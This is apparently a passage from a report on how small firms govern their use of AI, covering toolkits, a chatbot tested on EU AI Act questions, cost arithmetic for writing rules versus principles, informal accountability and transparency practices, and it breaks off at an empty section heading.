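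After the workshop, seven of the eight participants agreed that governance requirements compete with product improvements for limited time and resources. They were also fairly positive about the session, and one wrote that governance now seemed less like a "necessary evil". Six wanted developers to help implement new requirements, and four of those six also wanted developers to have a say in the decisions. But the forms asked for names and the organiser was a colleague, so some of the praise may have been politeness. The seven answers about competition for time are more convincing because they were not what a governance officer would hope to hear.

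The company was a favourable place to try this because it had two certificates, willing leaders and a governance officer who could read the law. That officer also had a professional interest in the work going well. The outside helper and the second researcher, who had no ties to the company, were partial safeguards against bias. The study records hours spent, tools installed and opinions, but no outcomes, such as whether the product made fewer errors or users caught more of them.

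The workshop and the three tracked actions took about 54 hours of staff time in total, not counting preparation. A small firm might be able to spare that time, but it is less likely to have someone who can derive 14 requirements from a statute. Even with that help, one participant complained that the requirements "could mean everything and nothing".

### Aids for firms without a governance officer

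Many organisations have published toolkits to fill this gap. In *Building Trustworthy AI Solutions*, Crockett, Colyer and colleagues (2021) first held two roundtables and a series of workshops in and around Manchester to ask SMEs what was stopping them from using such material. The firms lacked time, skills and training, and were unsure who would be liable if something went wrong. They found the UK data protection regulator's guidance on AI long and complicated, and one data scientist hadn't known that some of it existed.

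The researchers then collected 77 toolkits, and two or three experts scored each of them on 33 criteria. None met every need the firms had described. Of the toolkits, 69% had no worked examples, 83% had no training material, and 90% showed little or no sign that any SME had adopted them. Microsoft's toolkit for responsible innovation ranked first overall but had neither examples nor training guides. Consequence Scanning, a group exercise from the British think tank Doteveryone in which a team discusses what its product might do to people, was a better fit for small firms. It has a 27-page manual and can take as little as 90 minutes, the same as the startup's workshop, though it needs a strong facilitator. Firms that tried it in Manchester found it useful for thinking about harms, but said that using it at work would depend on their resources.

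Experts scored the toolkits by reading them, so the scores measure coverage and convenience, not whether firms that used the toolkits made better decisions. The figures are also five years old and predate the EU AI Act and the spread of chatbots. More tools are available now, but RAND's *Examining the landscape of tools for trustworthy AI*, which counted over 230 in the UK and the US, found limited evidence of formal assessment. RAIUK (2025), a British research programme on responsible AI, warns that so many toolkits could create a side industry of superficial compliance, in which organisations claim to be responsible without changing much.

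Small firms can also ask a chatbot about the EU AI Act. *TESSA* (Sillberg, Kemell and colleagues, 2026) describes one built for SMEs and others without legal training. The assistant is a version of ChatGPT customised with extra instructions, a guidebook on the Act, a collection of AI uses sorted by risk, and legal updates checked by a person. Before giving advice, it works out the AI use, the firm's role and the level of risk. The researchers put 100 questions to TESSA and to ordinary ChatGPT, both running on the same model, and a lawyer specialising in AI regulation reviewed the answers.

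| Lawyer's verdict, out of 100 answers | TESSA | Ordinary ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| Fully matched the expected answer | 71 | 70 |
| Strong on agreement with the law | 53 | 67 |
| Strong on clarity | 99 | 92 |
| Strong on encouraging responsible, proportionate practice | 84 | 76 |
| Strong overall | 59 | 75 |

TESSA was clearer than ChatGPT and gave better advice on good practice, but it was weaker on the law and overall. Two of TESSA's answers and none of ChatGPT's were wrong or misleading compared with the expected answers. The test should have favoured TESSA, because the expected answers came partly from Sillberg and colleagues' own guidebook, which TESSA had in its files. An earlier round of scoring with the help of a language model had put TESSA ahead by 90 to 83, but almost all of that lead disappeared when the lawyer checked the answers.

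For a small firm, the more important result may be that each system gave incomplete or wrong answers to about 30 of the 100 questions. Most of these answers left out a detail or an obligation, which is hard to spot for someone who doesn't know the law. Repeating the questions would not reveal the problem either, since both systems gave stable answers to 98 of the 100 questions when the researchers ran each question three times. No small firms took part in the test, so it is unknown whether owners would understand the advice or act on it.

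Governments also offer help. The G7's *Toolkit for Small and Medium-Sized Enterprises (SMEs) Deploying Artificial Intelligence (AI)* is a guide to available resources, mainly for deployers with fewer than 250 employees. It includes AI Management Essentials, a self-assessment tool whose UK government consultation ended in January 2025, and a Canadian standard, CAN/DGSI 101:2025, for organisations with fewer than 500 employees. The EU has an online service desk with a compliance checker. Jarvers and Papakyriakopoulos found that such resources help with interpreting the Act but do not tell a development team what to do.

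The testing behind these official aids appears to be thin. More than 260 people from 26 countries took part in the workshop and survey that informed the G7 toolkit, and the British tool went through a public consultation, but these methods collect opinions on what an aid should contain. The toolkit describes the purpose and content of the British tool and the Canadian standard but mentions no trials in firms. A trial could pick up problems that a consultation would miss. For example, the recruitment agency's office manager could truthfully tick a box on a self-assessment form to say that the agency keeps a list of its AI systems, even if the list left out an assistant that had arrived in last week's email update.

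## When a written rule is worth its cost

Toolkits and templates make rules easier to write, but a small firm still has to choose which decisions need one. The booking-software firm could write separate rules for pasting customers' messages, AI-drafted invoices and meeting notes, but this work would soon take up most of its office manager's time. Legal scholars have long debated a similar choice faced by lawmakers, and the economic arguments in that debate apply fairly well to a firm.

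### Rules and standards in law

Lawyers call a speed limit of 55 miles an hour a rule, and a duty to drive at a reasonable speed a standard. A legal standard works much like a principle in a firm, and is unrelated to management system standards such as ISO/IEC 42001.

Kaplow (1992), in *Rules Versus Standards*, distinguishes rules, whose content lawmakers settle before anyone acts, from standards, whose content a court settles afterwards. To set a speed limit, lawmakers have to work out once what speed is safe. A standard that only tells people to drive at a safe speed takes less work to write, but every driver has to interpret it, and so does every judge who hears a case. If the same situation comes up often, this repeated work soon exceeds the work of writing a rule. If it comes up rarely, or each case is different, much of the work of writing a rule is wasted.

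Kaplow also argued that people are more likely to follow a rule whose requirements they can easily learn than a standard whose content a court will supply later. The colleague at the booking-software firm who pasted in a whole message had skipped the work of interpretation, and the customer bore the risk.

A law can be a rule or a standard regardless of how detailed it is. "Never paste customer messages into a chatbot" is a seven-word rule. It is overinclusive because it forbids pasting a harmless question about opening hours, and underinclusive because it doesn't cover the email assistant. More detail would fix some of this, but the rule would take longer to write and read.

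In law, the state pays to write a rule, while citizens bear much of the cost of interpreting a standard. A small firm pays for both out of the same payroll, so it can compare the two costs directly.

### The break-even point

Kaplow's comparison, simplified for a single firm, comes down to an inequality. A rule is worth writing when

N × [(cp + ep) − (cr + er)] > F

- N is the number of decisions the rule will cover before it goes stale.
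- F is the cost of writing the rule and keeping it up to date.
- cp and cr are the costs of handling one decision under the principle and under the rule.
- ep and er are the expected losses from error per decision under the principle and under the rule.

The part in square brackets is what the rule saves on each decision. Both examples use invented figures, including staff time at €40 an hour.

| | Pasting customer text into a chatbot | Accepting a sensitive client |
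|---|---|---|
| Handling cost under the principle (cp) | €8 | €240 |
| Expected error under the principle (ep) | €4 | €1,000 |
| Handling cost under the rule (cr) | €1.33 | €80 |
| Expected error under the rule (er) | €2 | €1,500 |
| Saving per decision | €8.67 | −€340 |
| Cost of the rule (F) | €640 | Any amount |
| Decisions needed to break even | 74 | Never |

At the booking-software firm, a support worker needs 12 minutes to think a message through under the principle and two minutes to check the list of approved tools under the rule. A mistake costs the firm €400 on average. Mistakes happen once in 100 messages under the principle and once in 200 under the rule. Writing the rule and keeping it current takes 16 hours. At six messages a week, the rule pays for itself in a little over 12 weeks.

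Most of that saving is time. The rule would break even after 96 messages even if it prevented no mistakes, so the firm doesn't need a good estimate of its error rate. But the firm has to decide whose losses to count, because the €400 per mistake covers only its own, and a patient whose details reach an outside provider loses something too. If patients lost as much as the firm did, both error figures would double and the rule would break even after about 60 messages.

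The other example is the eight-person firm that ranks CVs. About twice a year, a prospective client such as a border agency or a gambling company makes someone at the firm uneasy. Three people discuss it for two hours, and 5% of the time they make a mistake that costs €20,000. If the firm replaced the discussion with a list of barred industries, someone would still need two hours to find out what the client does. The firm would turn away a border agency that only wants to hire translators, and accept a warehouse chain that plans to screen out union members. Costly mistakes would rise from 5% to 7.5% of decisions. The firm would lose €340 per decision even if the rule cost nothing to write, and more clients would increase the total loss.

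This second result is much less certain than the first. If the firm makes two such decisions a year and gets one in 20 wrong, it would expect one mistake a decade, so it can't learn its error rate from experience. If mistakes were no more common under the list than under the discussion, the list would save €160 per client and recover its €640 cost after four clients. For rare decisions, the inequality mainly shows what the founder has to believe for a rule to make sense.

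Some of the gap between large and micro businesses in the British survey of AI policies may reflect this arithmetic rather than neglect. A large support department might handle 74 messages in a morning, whereas a sole trader who pastes in one a week would need nearly a year and a half to reach that number. The survey can't show how many small firms made this calculation and how many never thought about it.

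### Rules for tools that keep changing

N depends on how often a decision comes up and how long the rule lasts, and AI affects both. *Bridging the Global Divide in AI Regulation* (2023) draws on Kaplow to argue that rules make sense as AI spreads through ordinary life, because lawmakers do the work of writing a rule once and can then apply it many times with little effort. *Interrogating LLM design under a fair learning doctrine* (2025), which covers copyright in AI training text, favours standards and warns that rules can quickly become obsolete. Both works are about law, but the booking-software firm faces the same pressures. Its staff paste more messages into the chatbot every month, and the chatbot's supplier keeps changing the product.

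Suppose an update makes the rule useless after eight weeks. By then it has covered 48 messages and saved €416, which is €224 less than the €640 it cost. The founder should probably still revise it, because the €640 is already spent and the revision only has to recover its own cost. If four hours of work (€160) keep the rule useful for another eight weeks, the revision recovers its cost after 19 messages and saves a further €416 in total, leaving the firm €32 ahead overall.

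A stale rule can also do harm. The supplier might change its terms and start keeping customers' messages for training. Staff who trust the approved list would keep pasting messages in, probably with less thought than if they had no list. Once the expected loss under the rule exceeds €10.67 a message, the firm would do better with the principle alone. This is a reason to put an expiry date on a list of tools, or to have someone reread it whenever a supplier announces an update.

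A firm can also write rules about things that change slowly. "Use only these two chatbots" may need revision whenever either product changes. "Health details stay inside our own booking system" would still apply after most updates, and it also covers an email assistant. It requires more interpretation, since staff have to decide whether a message like "I need to cancel, I've got a toothache" contains a health detail.

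### Braithwaite's case for principles

The arithmetic so far assumes that people can apply a rule more predictably than a principle. But John Braithwaite, an Australian scholar of regulation, argues in *Rules and Principles* (2002) that principles can give more certainty than rules in fields that are complex and changing.

Some of the evidence comes from nursing homes, for which Australia adopted 31 broad standards in 1987. These said, for example, that homes should offer a "homelike environment" and that staff should respect residents' dignity. Critics called them "motherhood statements". Braithwaite and Braithwaite (1995) admit in *The Politics of Legalism* that they had agreed with the critics and had been rather embarrassed by the standards when talking to American regulators, who had detailed guidelines and protocols.

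They then tested whether two sets of inspectors reached the same verdict. In a sample of 50 homes, an experienced nurse inspected at the same time as the government's team of two or three, without discussing the standards with them. The nurse and the team each rated every standard as met, needing action or needing urgent action. For "homelike environment", they gave the same rating in 88% of homes, and in 94% after comparing notes. The reliability coefficient for the homes' total scores was 0.93, where 1 would be perfect consistency. Braithwaite and Braithwaite conclude that the Australian ratings were more reliable than the American ones "by a wide margin", partly because they were broad.

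When a body of law contains many precise rules, some of them conflict, and an official has to choose which to apply. The written rule may also differ from the one in use. Braithwaite and Braithwaite give the example of a speed limit of 60 that police enforce only above 65 or so, unless the driver is rude to them. An employee with forty pages of AI rules could be similarly unsure which ones the founder cares about.

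Consistent ratings can still be wrong. As Braithwaite and Braithwaite point out, a 12-inch ruler that is really 13 inches long gives consistently wrong measurements. They tested agreement only within each of two states, and their fieldwork suggested serious inconsistency between states. Their raters were also trained inspectors, whereas three programmers and a founder may share much less understanding of what "fair" means.

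The most serious objection is that a vague standard gives power to whoever interprets it. Braithwaite and Braithwaite accept this and warn that standards lead to "unchecked domination" unless the people concerned form something of a community. In Australia, governments, the industry, professional bodies, unions and consumer groups negotiated the 31 standards together. At the CV firm, the founder decides what "be fair to applicants" means, the logistics company pays, and no applicant has a say.

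Tax experts disagree about whether broad principles work better than detailed rules. Pinder, in *The coherent principles approach to tax law design*, argued for the Australian Treasury that tax law based on principles could be both more certain and more flexible than detailed law. The accountancy body ACCA states in its tenets that principles-based regulation can reduce certainty. James, in *Humpty dumpty's guide to tax law*, notes that people who avoid tax exploit complex rules, but that the proposed remedy of broad principles gives tax authorities and courts the power to interpret them.

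A written rule commits the founder before anyone knows which customer it will inconvenience, and the programmer can point to the text later, although the founder can still write the rules to suit the business. *From Principles to Rules* (2024), on regulating the most advanced AI, argues that it is usually easier to check whether someone followed a rule than whether their behaviour was consistent with a principle. Staff will notice if the founder drops a written rule to keep the logistics company as a customer, but they may not notice if "fair" gradually comes to mean whatever that company wants.

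### An experiment with finance chiefs

Accounting uses both precise rules and broader principles, so the two can be compared directly. For years, American rules treated a lease as a purchase if it ran for at least 75% of the equipment's useful life. A company that wanted to keep the debt off its balance sheet could sign a lease for 74%. Under a less precise standard, the test would be whether the company was in effect buying the equipment.

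In *Principles-Based versus Rules-Based Accounting Standards*, Agoglia, Doupnik and Tsakumis (2011) ran two experiments in which chief financial officers made reporting decisions. They varied the precision of the accounting standard and the strength of the company's audit committee, the group of directors that oversees its accounts. Under the less precise standard, the officers agreed with one another more and were less likely to report aggressively, or present the accounts in an unduly flattering way. A strong audit committee made aggressive reporting less likely under the precise standard but made no difference under the less precise one.

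The result is evidence against the assumption that precise wording always makes decisions more uniform. It probably applies best to AI decisions where someone gains by only just complying with a rule. If the CV firm's rule allows an average gap of up to ten points between two groups' scores, a programmer under pressure from a customer can adjust the software until the gap is 9.9. The principle "Be fair to applicants" doesn't give the programmer a number to aim for. The support worker with a complaint email has much less reason to look for a loophole, so the experiment isn't a strong argument against the list of approved chatbots.

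Like the doctors in Mittelstadt's comparison, the finance chiefs also had shared professional training and outsiders who might challenge their judgement, which gave them a reason to apply a vague standard carefully. A founder interpreting an AI principle may not expect anyone to question the interpretation.

An audit committee is an oversight body, so the finding about audit committees suggests that a firm which relies on precise rules, and has nobody to police them, lacks a useful safeguard against gaming. The experiments compared strong committees with weak ones and did not test having no committee, so they don't show that principles work just as well without oversight.

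### Combining rules and principles

Few firms need to choose between rules and principles for everything. In an interview for The Regulatory Review's *Balancing Punishment and Persuasion*, Braithwaite advised regulators to consider which bright-line rules they need, but also to consider the principles behind them and test whether they are delivering on those principles. Regulation Asia's *Rules vs Principles* describes a finance study that also did not favor either approach overall, and that recommended some markets first set non-negotiable minimums in areas such as capital.

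A small firm might adopt two or three flat prohibitions and rely on principles for the rest. A prohibition that rarely applies can still be worth its cost if it is cheap to write and prevents a very costly mistake. Suppose a firm spends an hour, at a cost of €40, agreeing on the rule "never upload the patient database to an outside tool". If the rule cuts the chance of a €50,000 loss from one in 500 to one in 1,000 each time somebody is tempted, it saves €50 on average and covers its cost the first time. A prohibition is also harder to argue around than a principle when people are rushing to finish work.

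For sensitive clients, a fixed procedure would probably serve the CV firm better than a list of barred industries. The procedure could set out who joins the discussion and which five questions they must answer, and leave the decision to their judgement. If it took four hours to write and saved one hour per client, it would save as much time as it took to write after four clients, or two years. The saving is small, but the procedure would also make it harder for the founder to skip the discussion when money is short.

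Rules can have exceptions too. The booking-software firm might let staff depart from the approved list if they write a line explaining why, while allowing no exceptions to the ban on uploading the database. It should say in advance which rules allow exceptions, because otherwise each worker has to guess whether to follow the rule or the principle when the two conflict.

A firm that can't estimate N can start with the principle and keep a short note of each decision. If it records 20 nearly identical decisions a month, the €640 rule would pay for itself in under four months. If it records two a month, that would take just over three years, and by then the tool will probably have changed.

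## How small firms handle accountability without a board

Rules and principles depend on people to apply them and to speak up when a colleague ignores them. A firm with no oversight body still needs someone to interpret the principles, approve or stop projects, hear dissent and answer to outsiders. The founder, the technical lead or a colleague who happens to see the work may take on these tasks, but sometimes nobody does.

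Four studies describe how small firms handle accountability without a board. *Machine Learning Practices Outside Big Tech* (Hopkins and Booth, 2021) interviewed people who built or directed machine learning at smaller or less visible organisations. *Artificial Concepts of Artificial Intelligence* (Winecoff and Watkins, 2022) asked startup entrepreneurs about pressure from investors, clients and regulators. Both studies came out before ChatGPT, when a small firm that wanted AI often had to train or adapt a model itself. *Guardrails versus Gatekeepers* (Smith, Luka and colleagues, 2026) studied how product managers, who coordinate the teams that build software, use generative AI. *Ethics Practices in AI Development* (Baldwin, Ghanavati and Woersdoerfer, 2025) surveyed developers, managers, testers and others in August and September 2024.

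| Study | Participants | Size of their firms |
|---|---|---|
| Hopkins and Booth | 17 interviewees | Seven in the band with the fewest resources, generally under 15 employees; the largest had around 100 engineers |
| Winecoff and Watkins | 23 interviewees at 20 US startups | Selected by funding, not headcount: under $50 million raised, or no later than a Series B round |
| Smith and colleagues | 25 interviewees in the US; 303 survey respondents, mostly in the US and UK | Respondents gave a size, but the study has no breakdown |
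| Baldwin and colleagues | 414 survey respondents in 43 countries | About 40% in firms of up to 50 people |

Without that breakdown, the product managers' answers can't be treated as answers from small firms. Smith and colleagues adjusted their statistics for firm size, but they recruited some interviewees through a large global technology company, so big firms are probably well represented. All four studies also rely on what people said about their own work.

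### Who does the board's work

Whoever is building the product usually decides what a principle means in practice. At the eight-person firm that ranks CVs, the programmer partly decides what "fair" means by choosing which applicants to test the software on, perhaps without seeing this as a decision about fairness. Hopkins and Booth found that individual staff in their sample generally had more power to decide than their counterparts in large technology companies, but less developed ways of checking for bias. Eleven of the 17 interviewees worried about releasing a biased model, yet none reported an effective method for evaluating fairness. Many tried to collect more varied data, and a few hoped that letting users personalise the product would solve the problem.

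Without a board, accountability depends partly on personal opinion. A few of the entrepreneurs who spoke to Winecoff and Watkins had designed their algorithms to work equally well for different demographic groups. Others knew that AI can reproduce racial bias but thought race was irrelevant to their models, or that it mattered only in fields such as healthcare and finance. Such a view can easily become company policy in a startup where no one is appointed to question it.

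The smallest firms may also know less about the outside guidance that could inform these opinions. Baldwin and colleagues found that, among respondents with AI development experience, those in firms of up to five people and those in firms of more than 100 were the least familiar with AI laws and government frameworks. People who knew more about these frameworks also said they considered ethics more often in their work. Knowing more may have led them to do so, but people who already care about ethics are also more likely to read up on the law.

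The founder normally has the power to stop a product. One of Winecoff and Watkins's interviewees had refused client requests that the company was not comfortable with, and was looking for investors who could accept the lost sales. A step that a firm takes for ethical reasons and that loses it money, data or staff is better evidence of commitment than a page of principles, which costs almost nothing to publish. But not all founders can afford to refuse, and another entrepreneur described being able to turn down money as "a luxury".

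An executive can have mixed motives for vetoing automation. In Hopkins and Booth's study, the chief technology officer of a property startup was happy to automate quality checks but thought that people should keep valuing the properties, because prices depend on shifting human priorities. The officer also doubted that automation would earn back its cost.

Product managers seem much less likely to use a veto. Earlier research, based on what engineers and ethicists said about them, had portrayed them as gatekeepers who decide whether a product goes ahead. Smith and colleagues found that they saw themselves more as guardrails, upholding standards that senior leaders had set. When asked what they did to use AI responsibly, almost all described small steps, and hardly anyone mentioned anything as drastic as delaying a release. They may have had few reasons to delay one, failed to recognise those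 reasons, or felt unable to act. If this is also true in small firms, a founder who wants someone else to be able to stop a release should tell that person they have the authority to do it.

Someone has to look at what a system does before approving it. In 2021, ten of the 17 people Hopkins and Booth interviewed relied on test cases that they or their colleagues had picked by hand, a method one of them called "weak but useful". The habit seems to have lasted. In the 2024 survey, 60% of developers said they evaluated a model's results to reduce bias, more than chose any other method listed.

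Code review, in which a colleague reads a change before it goes live, is another informal check. Baldwin and colleagues found that developers were less likely to use peer review against bias than to check results or data. Reviewers may also miss bias because they are checking whether the code works. If the CV firm's programmer adds "months since last job" to the scoring, a colleague might confirm that the software counts the months correctly without asking whether they should affect the score.

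People in small firms mostly raise objections in conversation, which can fail even when everyone knows each other. The head of analytics at a small property company told Hopkins and Booth that a couple of colleagues already had a story in mind and rejected figures that contradicted it. Disputes at the company often needed outside mediation.

Founders can try to make it easier for staff to object. One product manager said that when leaders take responsible use seriously, other people feel free to "say the thing they're worried about". Smith and colleagues' survey results only partly support this. Respondents whose supervisors encouraged them to think about responsible use were more comfortable volunteering suggestions (a correlation of 0.56). But encouragement had almost no correlation (−0.02) with how big a challenge respondents considered discomfort about raising issues to be. It may be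 easier to get staff to offer ideas than to get them to say that something is wrong.

Small firms tend to answer only to the outsiders who pay them. The chief operating officer of a healthcare startup, one of the smallest organisations in Hopkins and Booth's study, explained to clinicians how to read the product's confidence scores and when to expect errors. The same officer considered the model's blind spots low risk because a mistake would lead to a $300 procedure instead of one costing $50 to $60. Hopkins and Booth remark that the patient might disagree. The clinicians had a contact at the startup, but it is unclear whether anyone would have been accountable to the patient.

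### Cheap checks and supported checks

Smith and colleagues divided eight practices into those that need only one careful person and those that need money, training or a manager's backing.

| Low-resource, individual actions | High-resource, collective actions |
|---|---|
| Considering and protecting data privacy | Auditing the AI tools |
| Asking about the data or model to understand its limits | Testing for bias or unfairness |
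| Documenting data and model decisions so that others can follow them | Adversarial testing, or deliberately trying to make a system misbehave |
| | Using methods that help explain a model's output |
| | Taking training in responsible AI |

An employee can protect data privacy without asking anyone, for example by leaving a customer's name out of a chatbot request. One interviewee routinely checked the web addresses and company names a chatbot supplied, because many of them were invented. Smith and colleagues call such steps "micro-moments". These steps fit easily into a working day because they don't noticeably delay the product.

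The more expensive practices depended more on what the employer had in place. Survey respondents said whether their employer had leaders committed to responsible AI, a set of principles, a policy on generative AI, and clear incentives to use it responsibly. The study compared the odds of following each practice between respondents with and without each of these. Among respondents whose employer had a policy, the odds of adversarial testing were 14.4 times as high. Among those whose employer had principles, the odds of training were 7.1 times as high, but the odds of protecting privacy were only 1.8 times as high. Committed leaders were linked to higher odds of every practice, by factors of 1.9 to 4.4. Incentives had no statistically clear link with protecting privacy or documenting decisions, which people seem to do without a reward. Only 19% of respondents reported clear incentives.

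For the largest of these results, Smith and colleagues describe a practice as up to 14 times more likely, but that figure is an odds ratio, which overstates the difference in likelihood. If 5% of people without a policy did adversarial testing, multiplying the odds by 14.4 would raise the share to about 43%, between eight and nine times as high.

The results also don't show that writing a policy causes firms to test. The same person reported both the policy and the practice, and a company that can pay for adversarial testing can probably also pay someone to write a policy. Adjusting for firm size and industry removes only part of this problem.

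The division has to be adapted for a firm of eight, where the only leader is a founder who works alongside the staff. The programmer could test for bias by changing the employment dates on 50 CVs and comparing the scores, which might take an afternoon and need only the founder's agreement. Many small firms would still be unable to commission an independent audit. A lack of skill may be a bigger obstacle than getting permission. Not knowing what responsible use looks like was the challenge Smith and colleagues' respondents chose most often (77%), while 46% said they lacked resources or tools. Similarly, a tester in Baldwin and colleagues' survey said the company did no risk or impact assessments because it lacked the resources and processes to do them effectively.

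### Strengths of informal accountability

Informal accountability can be fast. Some review boards need weeks to consider a complex model, whereas a programmer at a small firm can raise a concern with the founder and change the code the same day. A shopping startup in Hopkins and Booth's study adjusted its recommendation model to win more clicks. The model met this target but began to recommend blurry pictures and strange content. The team saw that these recommendations were not useful to customers and tightened its manual checks.

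People in small firms can also know their product well. The technology chief of a language-learning startup had learned from users' past complaints which errors mattered, and could judge new ones by intuition without first having to explain the product to a committee. An outside reviewer might have spotted problems the team had stopped noticing, but would have needed time to learn what the team already knew.

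These strengths are greatest when a fault is easy to see. Anyone who opened the shopping site could see a blurry picture. At the CV firm, a lower score for a career gap looks unremarkable on any single CV. The pattern appears only when someone compares many applicants, so a founder who reads a few rankings each week could miss it for years.

Correcting a model can also be slow, even when the decision to correct it is quick. A pet-care startup that analysed videos of dogs found that retraining on new data caused unpredictable drops in performance. It couldn't afford to train several versions and keep the best, as large companies often do, so it put off adding new and more varied data until users needed it. This kept results more consistent while the product was in testing, but Hopkins and Booth warn that the same delay in a released product could prolong bias.

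Generative AI has probably left small firms knowing less about what they sell. Even in 2021, one company had stopped using other firms' models because it found them hard to inspect when something went wrong. Smith and colleagues interviewed product managers who described similar uncertainty about the training data, biases and risks of the large models they used. A founder who knows the product well may still not know why its model prefers one applicant to another.

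### When the person who decides gains from the sale

The founder of the CV firm has to decide whether a biased score is serious enough to delay a release that the firm's largest customer wants on Friday. The founder also benefits if the release goes ahead. In the interviews with startups, this kind of pressure is clearest in how firms report accuracy.

One entrepreneur told Winecoff and Watkins that outsiders expected to see an accuracy of at least 90%, and that the company would switch from "top 3" to "top 5" accuracy if necessary. A prediction then counts as correct if the right answer is among the model's five best guesses instead of its three best, which raises the score without improving the model. According to the entrepreneur, people see a number starting with nine and "don't even think about what it's measuring".

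Another startup used more varied data to make its model work in more cases. Its accuracy then looked worse than that of competitors with more uniform data, and the company lost credibility. Founders who test honestly may therefore lose sales to competitors who don't. Hopkins and Booth similarly report that teams often use accuracy to satisfy investors, which can make varied data a lower priority.

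Winecoff and Watkins found that entrepreneurs tended to adjust what they told outsiders while trying to keep their internal methods sound. This decoupling is unusual because the firms' practice may have been more careful than their marketing. But the evidence for this comes from the entrepreneurs, who had good reason to describe their practice favourably. Even if the firms were careful, their customers were using a flattering number to decide whether to trust a product.

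Sales and ethics sometimes align. Several entrepreneurs wanted their models to work well across racial groups partly because they had international clients or diverse users. A fitness app that fails for some users may lose them, but job applicants rejected by CV-screening software aren't its customers, so they can't stop paying for it.

The more recent survey of product managers suggests that commercial pressure has persisted, although it asked about business pressure in general rather than conflicts of interest. On a scale from 1 to 5, respondents without incentives for responsible use rated business pressure as a challenge at 4.0 on average, compared with 3.4 among the rest. None of these studies shows how often such pressure changes a founder's decision. The interviews show that it affects how some firms present their products, but the entrepreneur who refused clients' requests shows that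 a founder can resist it.

### Responsibility that nobody holds

When several people could deal with a problem, each may assume that someone else will, which psychologists call diffusion of responsibility. Smith and colleagues found it among product managers who assumed that an ethics or compliance team was handling the issue. This form of diffusion mainly affects larger firms, since an eight-person company has no compliance team to rely on.

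In a small firm, responsibility is more likely to pass to someone outside the company. Five of the 17 people Hopkins and Booth interviewed thought they could safely release a possibly biased model because a person would make the final judgement. A clinician, for example, could overrule a wrong diagnosis. But Hopkins and Booth cite earlier research in which people tended to go along with a model's prediction even when they would have done better alone. Developers can therefore end up relying on users to catch mistakes when those users are trusting the model to be right.

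Firms can reduce this risk by showing users how uncertain a prediction is. A data scientist at a large, publicly listed pet-care company worried about undermining vets' expertise and was working with designers to do this. Two interviewees from the smallest organisations thought users were capable enough without such help. The difference could reflect resources as much as attitude, because the smallest organisations are unlikely to have designers to spare.

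In the 2024 survey, a manager similarly told Baldwin and colleagues that the company built what its client required and could not control how people used it. The survey also asked managers who was responsible for making sure their company followed AI principles, and allowed several answers.

| Responsible party | Share of managers naming it |
|---|---|
| AI development team | 64% |
| Upper management | 64% |
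| AI ethics committee | 43% |
| Internal legal and compliance team | 43% |

On average, each manager named just over two responsible parties. Sharing responsibility can work if each party has a clear task, but the survey doesn't show whether each did. The results are also a poor guide to small firms without an ethics committee, because they come from firms of all sizes and 55% of the managers said their company had set up such a committee. In many small firms, "the development team" and "upper management" would be two or three people, some of whom do both jobs. They could agree on who answers for each decision, but a small group won't necessarily do so.

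### Knowledge that leaves with one person

Hopkins and Booth found that their interviewees never codified their best practices for communicating, and relied on unwritten knowledge and what one called "water cooler talk". The technology chief of a consulting firm tracked large changes to data and models through informal discussions. An analytics head occasionally ran scripts to catch errors that had turned up before. Only the interviewee from a city government's analytics office described a deliberate effort to write such knowledge down, and Hopkins and Booth suspect this was because the office belonged to a public body.

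They expect undocumented knowledge to be forgotten, which is plausible, but they spoke to people at one point in time and did not follow a firm after someone left. The anti-trafficking study by Do-Ngoc and Carmel offers some direct support, as one interviewee described tools that lapsed after staff left. At the ten-person company with two certificates, AI governance had existed mainly in one officer's head, so certification does not remove the problem.

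Hopkins and Booth note that teams often built what they had learned into their code. If a programmer at a firm that scores CVs writes an automatic test that changes the dates on a CV and checks that the score stays the same, the test will keep running after the programmer leaves. But a successor who doesn't know why the test exists may delete it the first time it delays a release. A one-line comment explaining its purpose would help.

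Keeping old versions of data and models would also let a newcomer work out what had changed, but this can be expensive. The pet-care startup that analysed dog videos saved everything, and said it could afford the storage only because Google had given it free credit. One of the language-learning startups thought it was too early to invest in keeping versions.

Winecoff and Watkins cite research suggesting that founders typically continue to influence a startup's direction after they leave. If a founder made a habit of asking how applicants would see a decision, or of not asking, the firm could therefore keep that habit after the founder leaves.

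### When growth outruns conversation

Direct conversation becomes harder as a firm grows, because eight people form 28 possible pairs and 30 people form 435. A founder who once heard every argument about the product will miss most of them, and a new employee may never hear why the team stopped counting career gaps.

There is little evidence that this weakens accountability, since none of the four studies followed firms as they grew. The closest evidence comes from the survey by Baldwin and colleagues, in which a manager at a company with fewer than five workers said that keeping information up to date was "easy right now". The comment suggests that the manager expected it to get harder, but one person's expectation doesn't show at what size the difficulty begins.

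Larger firms seem to write more down. In the British survey of AI users, businesses with 10 to 49 employees were about twice as likely to have a formal AI policy as those with up to nine. The survey compared different firms at one time, so it can't show whether growing firms wrote policies because conversation had stopped working, a customer had asked for one, or they had hired someone who knew how.

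Growth can also bring knowledge of AI rules. Baldwin and colleagues' respondents from firms of six to 100 people were more familiar with AI laws and frameworks than those from firms of up to five. A startup that grows to 30 people may find it harder to talk everything through, but it is also more likely to employ someone who knows the rules.

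## How small firms handle transparency without formal reporting

A large company can employ someone to write a yearly public report on its use of AI. A small firm usually explains its AI when somebody asks, or when a change is big enough for people to notice. How well this works depends on the audience.

| Audience | What they need to know | Usual informal channel |
|---|---|---|
| Users | That AI is involved, where it tends to go wrong, how to reach a person | A label or short note in the product |
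| Business customers | What the system does, what data it uses, how well it works on cases like theirs, what has changed | A call, then release notes |
| Staff | Which tools they may use, known faults, the reasons for past decisions | A shared document or chat channel |
| Regulators | Who decided what, when, and on what evidence | Often none until they ask |

Suppose the booking-software firm launches its feature that predicts which patients will miss their appointments. Receptionists see a note beside each prediction: "Estimated by AI from past bookings. Often wrong for new patients." The founder phones the manager of every dental practice to explain the feature, and the support team keeps a shared document of known faults.

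The calls may work better than a report would. When one manager mentions a plan to demand deposits from patients with high scores, which the founder had never considered, they discuss what would happen to someone who missed appointments because of a hospital stay. But a call reaches only one person, and a receptionist who joins in May never hears what was said. Release notes last longer, but a practice could not learn from "improved predictions" that the software now uses patients' postcodes. The founder is also trying to sell the feature and may choose facts that help do so, like the startup that was ready to switch from reporting "top 3" accuracy to "top 5".

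A short email after each call could list what the feature does, what data it uses and where it fails. Writing it would take perhaps fifteen minutes, and the practice could show it to new staff. The firm would also have a dated record of what it told people, so a regulator would not have to rely on the founder's memory months later.

The table has no row for people whom a system assesses but who never use it. Only receptionists see the note, so patients with high scores learn about the feature only if the dental practice tells them. Similarly, applicants rejected by the CV-ranking software would learn about it only if the employer told them.

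### What suppliers pass on

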